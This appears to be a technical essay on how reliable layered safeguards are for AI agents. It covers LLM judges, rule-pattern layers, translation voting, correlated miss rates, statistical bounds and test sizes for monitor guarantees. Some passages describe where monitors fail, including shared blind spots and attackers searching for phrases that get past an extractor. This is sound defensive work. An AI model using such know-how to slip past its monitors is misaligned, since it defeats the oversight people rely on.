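Bayless and colleagues tested the system on 349 valid answers about policy documents and 173 others, most of which they made by removing, negating or merging conditions in valid ones. No human reviewed the translated policies. The researchers also tested a language model that judged the answers directly.

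| Method | Invalid answers approved | Valid answers approved (recall) | Precision | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 4.2% (22) | 31.7% (332) | 93.8% | 98.6% |
| Two of three translations agree | 4.0% (21) | 20.3% (213) | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| All three agree | 2.5% (13) | 15.6% (163) | 92.6% | 99.2% |
| One judge | 15.6% (81) | 53.5% (560) | 87.4% | 94.8% |
| Three judges, all agree | 5.0% (26) | 29.0% (304) | 92.1% | 98.3% |

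If translation errors were independent, all three translations would lead to approval of an invalid answer in under 0.01% of cases, and at least two would in about 0.5%. The measured rates were 2.5% and 4.0%. Requiring two of the three translations to agree removed one of 22 false approvals and more than a third of the correct ones. Dependence helped on valid answers, where all three translations led to approval in 15.6% of cases, compared with about 3% if they had been independent.

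Recall with two of three translations was slightly lower than the 24% expected if their errors were independent, which is odd because the errors are otherwise strongly correlated. This is probably because translations count as agreeing only if they match in meaning, and three translations can each support approval but still differ too much to match.

Requiring unanimity also raised the share of approvals that were wrong from 6.2% to 7.4%, because it removed 41% of the false approvals but 51% of the correct ones.

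The headline figure of over 99% is for soundness, which Bayless and colleagues define as one minus the fraction of all samples that were falsely approved. Thirteen false approvals in 1,566 samples give 99.2%. A system that approved nothing would score 100%. The score also depends on how many samples are invalid. A third were invalid here, but if half had been, the unanimous version would have scored 98.7% and missed the 99% target. If only one in ten had been, a single translation would have scored 99.6%.

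The counts behind these percentages are small. The version with one translation and the unanimous version differ by nine false approvals. The 1,566 samples are three times the 522 examples, presumably because each example ran three times. If so, the 13 false approvals could come from as few as five different answers.

All three translations of the answer use the same translated policy, which is in series with them, just as the rule engine is in the company's monitor. If the policy's translation lacks an exception, three perfect translations of the answer lead to the same wrong verdict. The published results do not separate such errors from those caused by mistranslated answers.

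A small test of human review shows how much the policy's translation can matter. Bayless and colleagues translated Ryanair's refund policy and then had people revise the translation over several hours. The policy says that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, but much later it makes an exception for passengers the airline denied boarding. The automatic translation turned both statements into unconditional rules, so the solver reported a contradiction whenever a passenger had been denied boarding.

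| Ryanair policy | Invalid answers approved | Valid answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Without human review | 2 of 18 | 11 of 44 |
| With human review | 0 of 18 | 20 of 44 |

Voting reduced one kind of error and increased the other, but the review reduced both, as expected from repairing a block that is in series in both diagrams. The evidence is weak because there were only 62 tests, and the reviewers held out only a third of them while they worked.

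Some rejected answers can be revised automatically instead of going to a person. Bayless and colleagues gave the solver's explanation to a language model and let it revise the answer. On policies from six businesses, the share of approved answers rose from 10.8% to 43.9% after three rounds. Repeated attempts also give wrong answers more chances to be approved, so a second test included 14 questions that the documents could not answer. After up to ten rounds, the system had approved an answer to one of these questions. Three judges who had to agree approved answers to nine, and a single judge approved answers to all 14.

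### Rules and judges for agent actions

Developers often stack safeguards on the assumption that their miss rates multiply. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are fully correlated (Dung and Mai, 2025, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*). *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026) measured how often different safeguards miss the same dangerous action.

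Yang tested one rule layer of 174 text patterns and four language models as judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5) on 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, such as commands and tool calls. Each action was labelled allow, warn or block. The layers were in parallel for catching violations, since any layer could stop an action and the stack missed a dangerous one only if every layer did.

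Of the 560 actions that should have been blocked, Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5%. Both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases (29 actions), compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The rule layer missed 13.4%, but it and Opus both missed only 1.3% (7 actions), close to the 1.4% expected under independence. A rule layer that matches text patterns doesn't use a language model's output, so it won't necessarily miss the same actions as a language model.

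Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent layers,

n = ln(P) / ln(g)

where P is the share of dangerous actions that all layers miss and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. For Haiku and Opus, ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) is about 1.3, so the two judges are worth 1.3 independent layers. The rule layer and Opus are worth 2.1. Two layers that always fail together score exactly 1 only if their miss rates are equal. If one is better, the pair can't miss more than the better layer does, and the lowest possible score rises. For GPT-5.5 and the rule layer it is 1.36, so a score has to be read against its own minimum.

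| Pairs | Equivalent layers, escalation counts as caught | Equivalent layers, escalation counts as missed |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges (six pairs) | 1.21–1.57 | 1.22–1.44 |
| Rule layer and one judge (four pairs) | 1.80–2.13 | 1.86–2.09 |

The two columns differ because a layer could also return "review", which sends the action to a person. GPT-5.5 did so on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if those count as caught, which makes it look by far the best judge, but 9.8% if they count as missed, only slightly better than the 10.9% for Opus. As a fourth judge, it appeared to catch 21 actions that the three Claude models had missed, but for 8 of them it had only returned "review". The choice of scoring reversed five of Yang's conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that escalated most. Counting escalations as caught is right only where somebody reviews them, and the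 study included no reviewers.

A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to what it added. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting escalations as misses. But the extra rules caught nothing that any panel of three judges had missed, and all four judges had already stopped almost all the newly caught actions.

Even an independent layer can miss too much to be useful. On 87 dangerous actions from areas that the rules weren't written for, such as cloud identity and software supply chains, the rule layer missed 52.9%. Its miss rates on the other two collections were about 6%, but developers had tuned the rules on one and patched them after testing on the other. A company should therefore expect a miss rate closer to the higher figure when its agents start doing a new kind of work. At that rate, even a fully independent layer lets through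 about half of what its partner misses.

Yang also ran the rule layer and three Claude judges on 558 risky scripts from another research team. Every layer missed most of them, and the rule-judge pairs fell about midway between full dependence and independence. Yang's planned statistical test also failed to establish independence on the main data, so those results show only that the study detected no dependence between rules and judges. The results come from labelled examples, without an attacker who adapts to the safeguards, so they don't show how the same pair would perform against one.

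The study reports no false alarm rates for whole stacks, but its data give the rate for one pair of layers. On 246 harmless actions, the rule layer and a DeepSeek judge each raised 17 false alarms (6.9%), 6 of them on the same actions. Together they would stop 28 harmless actions (11.4%), compared with about 13% if their errors were independent. These layers are in series in the diagram for letting harmless actions through, so shared false alarms lower the combined rate.

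The error rates of single judges were unstable across runs. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions and raised 4 false alarms on 379 harmless ones, while in a later run the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 and raised 76. The model version explains only part of this difference, because an earlier run recorded as Sonnet 4.6 produced 38 misses and 6 false alarms. The provider also answered requests for Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 on 50 of 112 batches. But the difference between the two kinds of pair persisted in every full rerun, so a company could rely more on a finding that two layers complement each other than on either layer's measured miss rate.

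### A vote among fifteen models

Adding voters doesn't solve the problem if they tend to be wrong together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provides no way to identify which one. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

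The vote did better than the average model, which scored about 75%, but 15 independent models with that average would have produced a correct majority about 98% of the time. Most of this shortfall is due to shared errors, the explanation Manrique and colleagues give. The vote also gave the weakest model, at 57.7%, the same weight as the strongest.

Some of the hardest questions concerned a resolution whose text the models did not have, and voting could not supply that text. Adding more extractors likewise cannot recover an approval from a part of the email thread that the program has cut off.

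### Implied values of β

These measurements allow a rough estimate of β for language models that answer the same question. If Q is the error rate of one model and P is the share of cases on which all m models are wrong, the beta-factor model gives

P = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]^m

Solving for β gives the last column of the table. Where the error rates differ, Q is their average.

| Source and group | Wrong alone | All wrong | If independent | Implied β |
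|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayless and colleagues: three translations | 4.2% | 2.5% | 0.008% | 0.59 |
| Bayless and colleagues: three judges | 15.6% | 5.0% | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| Yang: Haiku and Opus | 10.5% | 5.2% | 1.1% | 0.46 |
| Yang: rule layer and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.3% | 1.4% | about 0 |
| Vivekanantha and colleagues: two extractors, incorrect fields | 6.5% and 5.5% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.64 |

Every value for a group of language models is at least three times the 0.1 that nuclear engineers use for a first screening. The value of 0.59 is probably too high for the translations themselves, because some of those errors may be in the shared policy. All the groups except the two extractors were judging or translating, and none of the values measures how one extractor's errors on ten facts coincide.

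The model also treats the shared part as a minimum that no further judge can lower, but Yang's data show that another judge can catch some errors that two judges share. With β at 0.46, the shared part comes to about 27 dangerous actions. Adding Sonnet to Haiku and Opus left 26 that all three missed, which fits the model, but adding GPT-5.5 then reduced the number to 5, or from 32 to 19 if escalations count as missed.

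Where nobody has measured the dependence, analysts sometimes borrow a number. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, reviewed 49 studies and found none that measured how errors spread through a chain or panel of judges. They therefore modelled three judges who are each wrong 15% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong in about 6% of cases if the judges were independent. With a correlation r of 0.6, they calculate

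P(majority wrong) = 6% + 0.6 × (15% − 6%) ≈ 11.4%

Three judges would then remove only about a quarter of a single judge's errors, at three times the cost. The formula requires a measure of how often two judges are both wrong, but 0.6 is Kim and colleagues' figure for how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. Because 0.6 is also near the top of the range in the table, the result is plausible for a pessimistic case.

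Li and colleagues also model three judges in sequence, each checking a different aspect of a hospital discharge summary. If the judges are independent, at least one errs in 39% of cases. The review states that correlation raises this figure, but its own formula gives about 19% at r = 0.6. A decrease is correct, because one error is enough to make the sequence fail, and correlated errors tend to fall in the same cases.

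## What can be guaranteed, and how much testing it takes

### Correct reasoning and true verdicts

A company can prove that its rule engine applies the rules correctly. Ten release conditions allow only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of true and false labels, so a program can check the verdict for each one. The proof guarantees a correct verdict whenever the labels are right and the rules express the policy. Nobody can prove anything similar about the step from a file to its labels.

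Formal guarantees for hybrid systems are often limited in this way. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) describes a system that asks a language model whether it can verify each basic statement and whether it can refute it. The system then uses a logic to reason from both answers. Soundness means that the logic derives only what follows from its premises, and completeness means that it derives everything that follows. Both properties are relative to the model's answers, so if the model reports that it can verify an approval that nobody gave, the system reasons soundly from a false premise.

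A theorem in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) implies that no useful monitor can offer an absolute guarantee about its verdict. A guard gives the same verdict in any two situations that produce the same observations. To never accept an unacceptable action, it must reject every observation that such an action could produce. The rule engine's only observation is a row of ten labels. Ten "true" labels usually come from a compliant file, but they can also come from a file with a spurious approval. The engine could therefore rule out missed violations only by releasing no files, and a monitor that does release files can support only claims about probabilities.

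### A fallible channel and one that may be perfect

Reliability engineers can count a component's probable freedom from faults when they assess how reliable a whole system is. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) developed a way to do this from the case of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for a believable claim that it has no faults, so it was required to fail on at most one demand in a thousand. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it may have no design faults.

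Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand. The reactor keeps running when it should stop only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Perfection is a property of B as a whole, not of its behaviour on one demand, so A's failure on a hard demand does not make B any more likely to be imperfect. It follows that

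P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

The bound needs no covariance between the channels' difficulties, which two fallible channels would require. Assessors don't know either probability exactly, however, and some doubts affect both channels, such as whether anyone understood the safety requirements. Littlewood and Rushby put those doubts into a separate probability C:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

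Here P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates assuming no such shared problem exists. If C is 1 in 100,000, P_A is 1 in 1,000 and P_B is 1 in 100, the bound is about 2 in 100,000, and half of it comes from C.

A proven rule engine can't serve as channel B, because the argument requires that either channel can prevent a failure by itself, and the engine is in series with the extractor. If the extractor labels an outside recipient internal, a perfect engine correctly concludes that the consent rule does not apply. Suppose the extractor gets the facts wrong on 2% of violations and the engine has a 1% chance of being faulty. Either fault is enough to miss a violation, so the upper bound on the chance of missing one is the sum, 3%, rather than the product, 0.02%.

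The company could instead treat the AI agent as channel A and the whole monitor as channel B, since a violation gets through only if the agent attempts it and the monitor misses it. Littlewood and Rushby analyse this arrangement for aircraft, where a simple monitor checks a complex system:

rate of undetected failures ≤ M + F_A × P_B

F_A is the failure rate of the complex system, P_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures from parts they share, such as sensors. A monitor whose extractor is known to miss violations is certainly imperfect, so P_B is 1 and including the monitor does not lower the failure rate the formula gives. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, relaxes perfection to "quasi-perfection", a failure rate very close to zero, but 2% is far too high to qualify.

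Excluding extraction from the claim of perfection doesn't help either. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the match between a monitored property and the event it stands for varies from case to case, so engineers must measure its reliability. An extracted label also stands for an event, so its reliability must be measured too. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as impossible, and therefore as evidence of a faulty data bus. The aircraft had stalled and was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as specified, but the reset it triggered blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. *Models Are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the view in dependability engineering that nobody can assure the accuracy of a world model built by machine-learned perception.

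The company is left with a conditional probability, the chance that a violation goes undetected if the agent attempts one. Suppose the agent attempts a violation in 1 of every 1,000 actions. If the 3% bound holds for those violations, at most 3 in 100,000 actions are undetected violations. But the agent and the extractor read the same email thread, and both may misread "I'll ask my manager tomorrow". If half of the agent's violations come from misreadings that the extractor shares, the bound rises to about 52 in 100,000. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) confines machine learning to the sensor so that engineers can verify the guard, but it too flags the case in which both rely on a similar stream of data.

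The argument still holds for conditions that need no extractor. A short program could read the address from the message header and block any file sent to an address that is not on a list of approved recipients. The company could claim that this program is probably perfect for that one condition, and multiply the probabilities for violations of that condition. The program must be able to block a file by itself, whatever label the extractor gives the recipient.

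### Bounds that assume nothing about dependence

Suppose the extractor misses each of the ten release conditions in 20 of 1,000 compliant files. If no two misses ever fall in the same file, the monitor holds 200 files. If all the misses fall in the same 20 files, it holds 20. The false alarm rate therefore lies between 2% and 20%, whatever the dependence. For errors with probabilities q₁ to qₙ,

max(qᵢ) ≤ P(at least one error) ≤ q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ

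The upper limit is the union bound. For errors that must all occur together, the upper limit is the probability of the rarest one. The lower limit comes from applying the union bound to the correct labels, because the probability that at least one label is correct is at most the sum of (1 − qᵢ):

q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ − (n − 1) ≤ P(all errors) ≤ min(qᵢ)

If the left side is negative, the lower limit is zero. These are the Boole–Fréchet bounds. Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, constructs the arrangements of errors that reach such limits, so nobody can tighten them without more information. With every error at 2%, they give:

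| What has to go wrong | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of ten conditions missed | 2% | 18.3% | 20% |
| Three broken conditions all passed | 0% | 0.0008% | 2% |
| At least two of three extractors wrong about one fact | 0% | 0.12% | 3% |

The highest possible false alarm rate is less than a tenth above the rate if errors were independent, so the company can promise not to exceed that maximum without studying how errors depend on each other. For three spurious facts at once, the highest possible rate is 2,500 times the rate under independence. Without evidence about joint errors, the company can promise no more about a file that breaks three conditions than about a file that breaks one.

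Measuring how often the extractor wrongly passes two conditions together gives a tighter limit on how often it wrongly passes all three. In the imaginary test of 10,000 files used to estimate the beta factor, it wrongly passed each pair of conditions in 0.35% of files. It cannot wrongly pass all three more often than it wrongly passes any two of them, so the limit for three falls from 2% to 0.35%, apart from sampling error.

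The last row shows that a majority vote can be worse than a single extractor. Three extractors with 2% error rates make 60 errors in total per 1,000 files. If every error is shared by exactly two extractors, the majority is wrong in 30 files, compared with 20 for a single extractor. Salako's formula also covers extractors with unequal error rates. If the rates are 2%, 2% and 10%, the weakest extractor could be wrong whenever either of the others is, which would make the majority wrong in up to 4% of files. *Fixed-Point Characterisations of Extremal Distributions under Partial Distributional Constraints* (2026) extends this kind of calculation to problems where the analyst has other partial information about the probabilities.

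The bounds also apply to the scores that PL-Guard combines. For the balloon question, they put the combined score between 0.488 (0.867 + 0.621 − 1) and 0.621, a range that includes the threshold of 0.5. In the request for another person's official record, which Chatterji and colleagues also trace, unsafe compliance could not exceed 0.060 and over-refusal could not exceed 0.469, so neither rule could have reached the threshold under any dependence.

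A designer could send a case to a person whenever the range includes the threshold. This would work for PL-Guard's two-fact rules if the scores were calibrated, but they are not. It would work badly for a ten-condition checklist, because ten facts that each score 0.94 give a range from 0.40 to 0.94. An extractor with scores slightly below 1 would therefore send almost every case to a person.

### How many cases a test needs

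The error rates in the bounds have to come from tests. Suppose the monitor misses a share q of violations, and the company tests it on N violations drawn independently. The monitor catches all of them with probability (1 − q)^N. For q = 1% and N = 300, that is 4.9%. A company whose monitor catches 300 out of 300 can claim a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence, because a worse monitor would pass the test less than one time in twenty. Setting (1 − q)^N to 0.05 gives q ≈ 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three.

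If the monitor misses a few violations, the company can use the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its upper limit is the miss rate at which so few misses would have only a 5% probability. The table shows roughly how many violations the test needs for a claim at 95% confidence:

| Misses in the test | Miss rate below 1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
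| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 | 47,500 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

The company must choose the number of cases in advance. If it keeps adding files until the result is good enough, or corrects the prompt and retests on the same files, the stated confidence is too high.

Littlewood and Rushby consider testing feasible for failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000 if cases appear in the test with the same probabilities as in operation and the testers can tell whether each result is right. Both conditions are hard to meet here. If one action in 1,000 is a violation, people have to check about 300,000 actions to find 300 real violations. Constructed violations take less work to collect but may be easier to detect. And if the people who label the files overlook 1% of violations, their test cannot establish a miss rate of 0.1%.

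The cases must also be independent. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong et al., 2026) warns that an agent's steps are not independent, because each depends on what came before. Suppose the 300 violations come from 30 conversations with ten violations each, and the extractor either catches all ten in a conversation or misses all ten. The test then has only 30 independent cases, so a perfect score supports a miss rate below 9.5% rather than below 1%.

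Joint errors are much rarer than single ones. Among 1,000 files that break the same two conditions, independent errors at 2% would coincide in 0.4 files on average. If the company finds no coincidence, it can claim a joint rate below 0.3%, which is more than seven times the independent value of 0.04%. A beta factor of 0.1 would produce 2.3 coincidences on average, but none in about one test out of ten, so the test would not reliably detect it. With 10,000 files and four coincidences, the upper limit on the joint rate falls to 0.09%. Chen had the same difficulty with 15 language models, which were all wrong on 6 of 200 hard questions. The estimated rate at which all 15 are wrong together is 3%, with an exact 95% interval from 1.1% to 6.4%.

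Compliant files offer more data, because ten conditions form 45 pairs. If misses were independent, 1,000 compliant files would contain about 18 pairs of misses in the same file, which is enough to show whether misses cluster in general, but not which spurious facts occur together.

### Testing facts or testing verdicts

A company that wants to guarantee a false alarm rate below 5% can test the verdicts directly. Sixty compliant files without a false alarm are enough for 95% confidence. The company can also test the ten facts separately and combine the results with the union bound, which requires each miss rate to be below 0.5%. The chances that the ten claims are wrong also add up, so each claim needs 99.5% confidence. That takes about 1,060 compliant files without a miss, nearly 18 times as many, though each file can test all ten facts. An extractor that misses each fact 2% of the time would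 almost certainly fail both tests.

Littlewood and Rushby summarise a related result as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that channel A fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that channel B's probability of imperfection is below 1 in 10,000, they can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 100 million demands.

Testing verdicts also covers dependence between errors, mistakes in the rules and failures in the hand-over to the engine, so the company does not have to model them. But the result holds only for the rules and mix of files tested. If the company adds a condition, it must test again, whereas with known error rates for single facts it can calculate a bound for the new rule immediately. A file also passes a verdict test when two wrong labels cancel out.

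The overall miss rate can also be low when the rate for one kind of violation is high. If only 3 of the 300 test violations involve an expired confidentiality agreement, catching all three shows only that the miss rate for that kind is below 63%. To show a miss rate below 1% for each of the ten ways to break a single condition, the company needs about 300 test violations of each, or 3,000 in total.

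Bensalem and colleagues divide the safety checks on a care robot into three layers, with illustrative success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%. All three layers succeed together 78.7% of the time if they are independent, and at least 77.0% of the time even if they are not. They propose measuring each layer only on plans that the earlier layers handled correctly, which lets testers multiply the rates without assuming independence. With illustrative rates of 95%, 94% and 96%, the product is 85.7%. The company could likewise measure how often all the labels are right, and then how often the verdict is right when they are. The product is a lower limit on the share of right verdicts, because some verdicts are right despite wrong labels. The uncertainty in the product still grows with every layer, because each measurement adds its own.

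### Calibration and conformal prediction

Some methods use the extractor's scores as well as its labels. An extractor is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the facts it scores at 0.9 are true. Language models often aren't calibrated. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Their average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while their error ranged from 3% on extracting fields from text to 80% on one set of open questions. Even calibrated scores for single facts don't determine the probability that several facts are all true. If two facts each have a perfectly calibrated score of 0.9, the probability that both are true can be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9.

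Conformal prediction gives a guarantee even if the extractor's scores are badly calibrated. Suppose the company has 999 labelled cases of one fact. For each case it calculates a nonconformity score, such as one minus the extractor's score for the correct label. For a 95% target, it uses the 950th smallest nonconformity score as the threshold. On a new case, it keeps every label whose nonconformity score is no higher than the threshold. If exactly one label remains, the monitor uses it, and otherwise a person decides.

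*Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the standard result that, with n calibration cases, the set of remaining labels contains the correct one with a probability between 95% and 95% + 1/(n + 1). The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that the new case is as likely as any calibration case to appear at any position in the sequence. The upper limit also requires that no scores tie.

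The 95% is an average over all cases, so the error rate can exceed 5% within some groups of cases. Suppose both labels remain for 400 of 1,000 cases, and a person decides those. Those sets always contain the correct label, so all 50 permitted errors can fall among the other 600 cases, and 8.3% of the automatic labels can be wrong. The error rate can be even higher for rare kinds of case. If one case in 1,000 is a violation, a monitor can get every violation wrong and still meet a 95% target. The company can calibrate on violations alone, but it needs at least 19 of them for a 95% target and 99 for a 99% target.

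Calibrating ten conditions separately at 95% guarantees only that all ten sets are right in at least half of the files. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) avoids this loss by calibrating a single number, the largest nonconformity score among all the stages of a pipeline. If the largest score is below the threshold, so is every stage's score, and the usual guarantee therefore covers every stage at once.

Kotte tried this on a pipeline that finds names in news text, links them to a database and assigns each a type. With a 90% target, separate calibration covered all three stages in 86.5% of cases, dividing the permitted error equally among the stages covered them in 93.4%, and the largest-score method covered them in 96.4%. In a synthetic version with six stages, coverage with separate calibration fell to about 53%, close to 0.9⁶.

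These results are weaker evidence than they appear because, according to the paper's appendix, the scores come from the models' predicted labels rather than the correct ones. The reported coverage therefore measures how often the models were confident enough, not how often they were right. With an 80% target, the method also covered only 76.6%. The theorem holds if the scores come from correct labels, so a company using the method for its checklist would need people to label all ten conditions on every calibration file.

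*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) presents the method closest to the design of a hybrid monitor. The method builds one set of possible values for the facts and another for the conclusion, then refines them so that they agree with the rules. Without this step, the fact set could imply that a file may go out while the verdict set contained only "hold". The paper reports high coverage on eight image and text datasets, even where the rules were incomplete or partly wrong.

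No choice of threshold can avoid a minimum amount of escalation. Suppose the monitor holds 18.3% of compliant files by mistake, and the company accepts errors on only 5% of the compliant files that the monitor decides alone. Even if the scores picked out the wrong verdicts perfectly, people would have to decide at least

(18.3% − 5%) / (100% − 5%) = 14%

of these files. Kotte derives this limit for any method and finds that it explains many failures to certify. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, the most successful of three statistical methods certified only 80 at strict targets, because the models' error rates were usually above the target to begin with.

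### New files, new models and attackers

Kotte also set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another on which the model's error rate was above the target. The resulting error exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. A statistical check that was given the correct answer for every case rightly certified none of the 16, but a company would have to label every case to run the same check.

Changes affect the different guarantees as follows:

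| Guarantee | New mix of files | New extractor version | Attacker who writes part of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engine applies the rules correctly | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Dependence-free bounds | Hold with new error rates | Hold with new error rates | Hold, but an error rate may approach 100% |
| Miss rate from a test | Needs a new test or new weights | Needs a new test | Does not apply |
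| Conformal coverage | Needs new calibration | Needs new calibration | Does not apply |

If only the proportions of file types change and the company knows the miss rate for each type, it only needs to reweight those rates. If the monitor misses 1% of violations in typed forms and 10% in scans, it misses at most 10% in any mixture of the two. A new extractor version can change both rates. Bensalem and colleagues note that the structure of their argument still applies to an updated model, but that testers must estimate every probability again. If a vendor updates the model monthly, the company must test it on at least 300 fresh violations each month to claim a miss rate below 1%.

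An attacker chooses cases instead of drawing them at random. If one misleading phrase in 1,000 gets past the extractor, an attacker who tries 1,000 phrases has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then use it every time. Catching 300 attacks out of 300 therefore supports a claim only about that collection of attacks. The guarantee still holds for checks that don't depend on text the attacker can write, such as comparing the actual delivery address with the approved list.

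### A template for the claim

A company can state what it knows in one sentence:

*For [population], with [versions of the extractor and the rules], the monitor misses at most [rate] of [kind of violation] and stops at most [rate] of compliant actions, at [confidence], assuming [dependence].*

The details could look like this for the release checklist:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | English-language files that staff sent to outside firms by email from September to November 2026 |
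| Versions | Extractor 4.2, rule set 17 |
| Missed violations | Below 1% of files that lack a manager's approval and meet the other nine conditions |
| False alarms | At most 21% of compliant files |
| Confidence | 95% for each rate, so at least 90% for both together |
| Evidence | No releases among 300 files from which staff had removed the approval; 183 of 1,000 compliant files held |
| Dependence | No assumption about errors on different facts, because the test scored whole verdicts; one file per conversation, so that cases are independent |
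| Other assumptions | Files with a removed approval are as hard to read as real violations, and the human labels are correct |
| Not covered | Other kinds of violation, and text written to mislead the extractor |
| Valid until | The extractor, the prompt, the rules or the mix of files changes |

In the example, the company makes no separate claim about files that break two conditions. To claim that the monitor releases fewer than 0.1% of these files, the company would have to assume that the two errors are nearly independent, or test about 10,000 files that break both conditions and find that the monitor releases no more than four.
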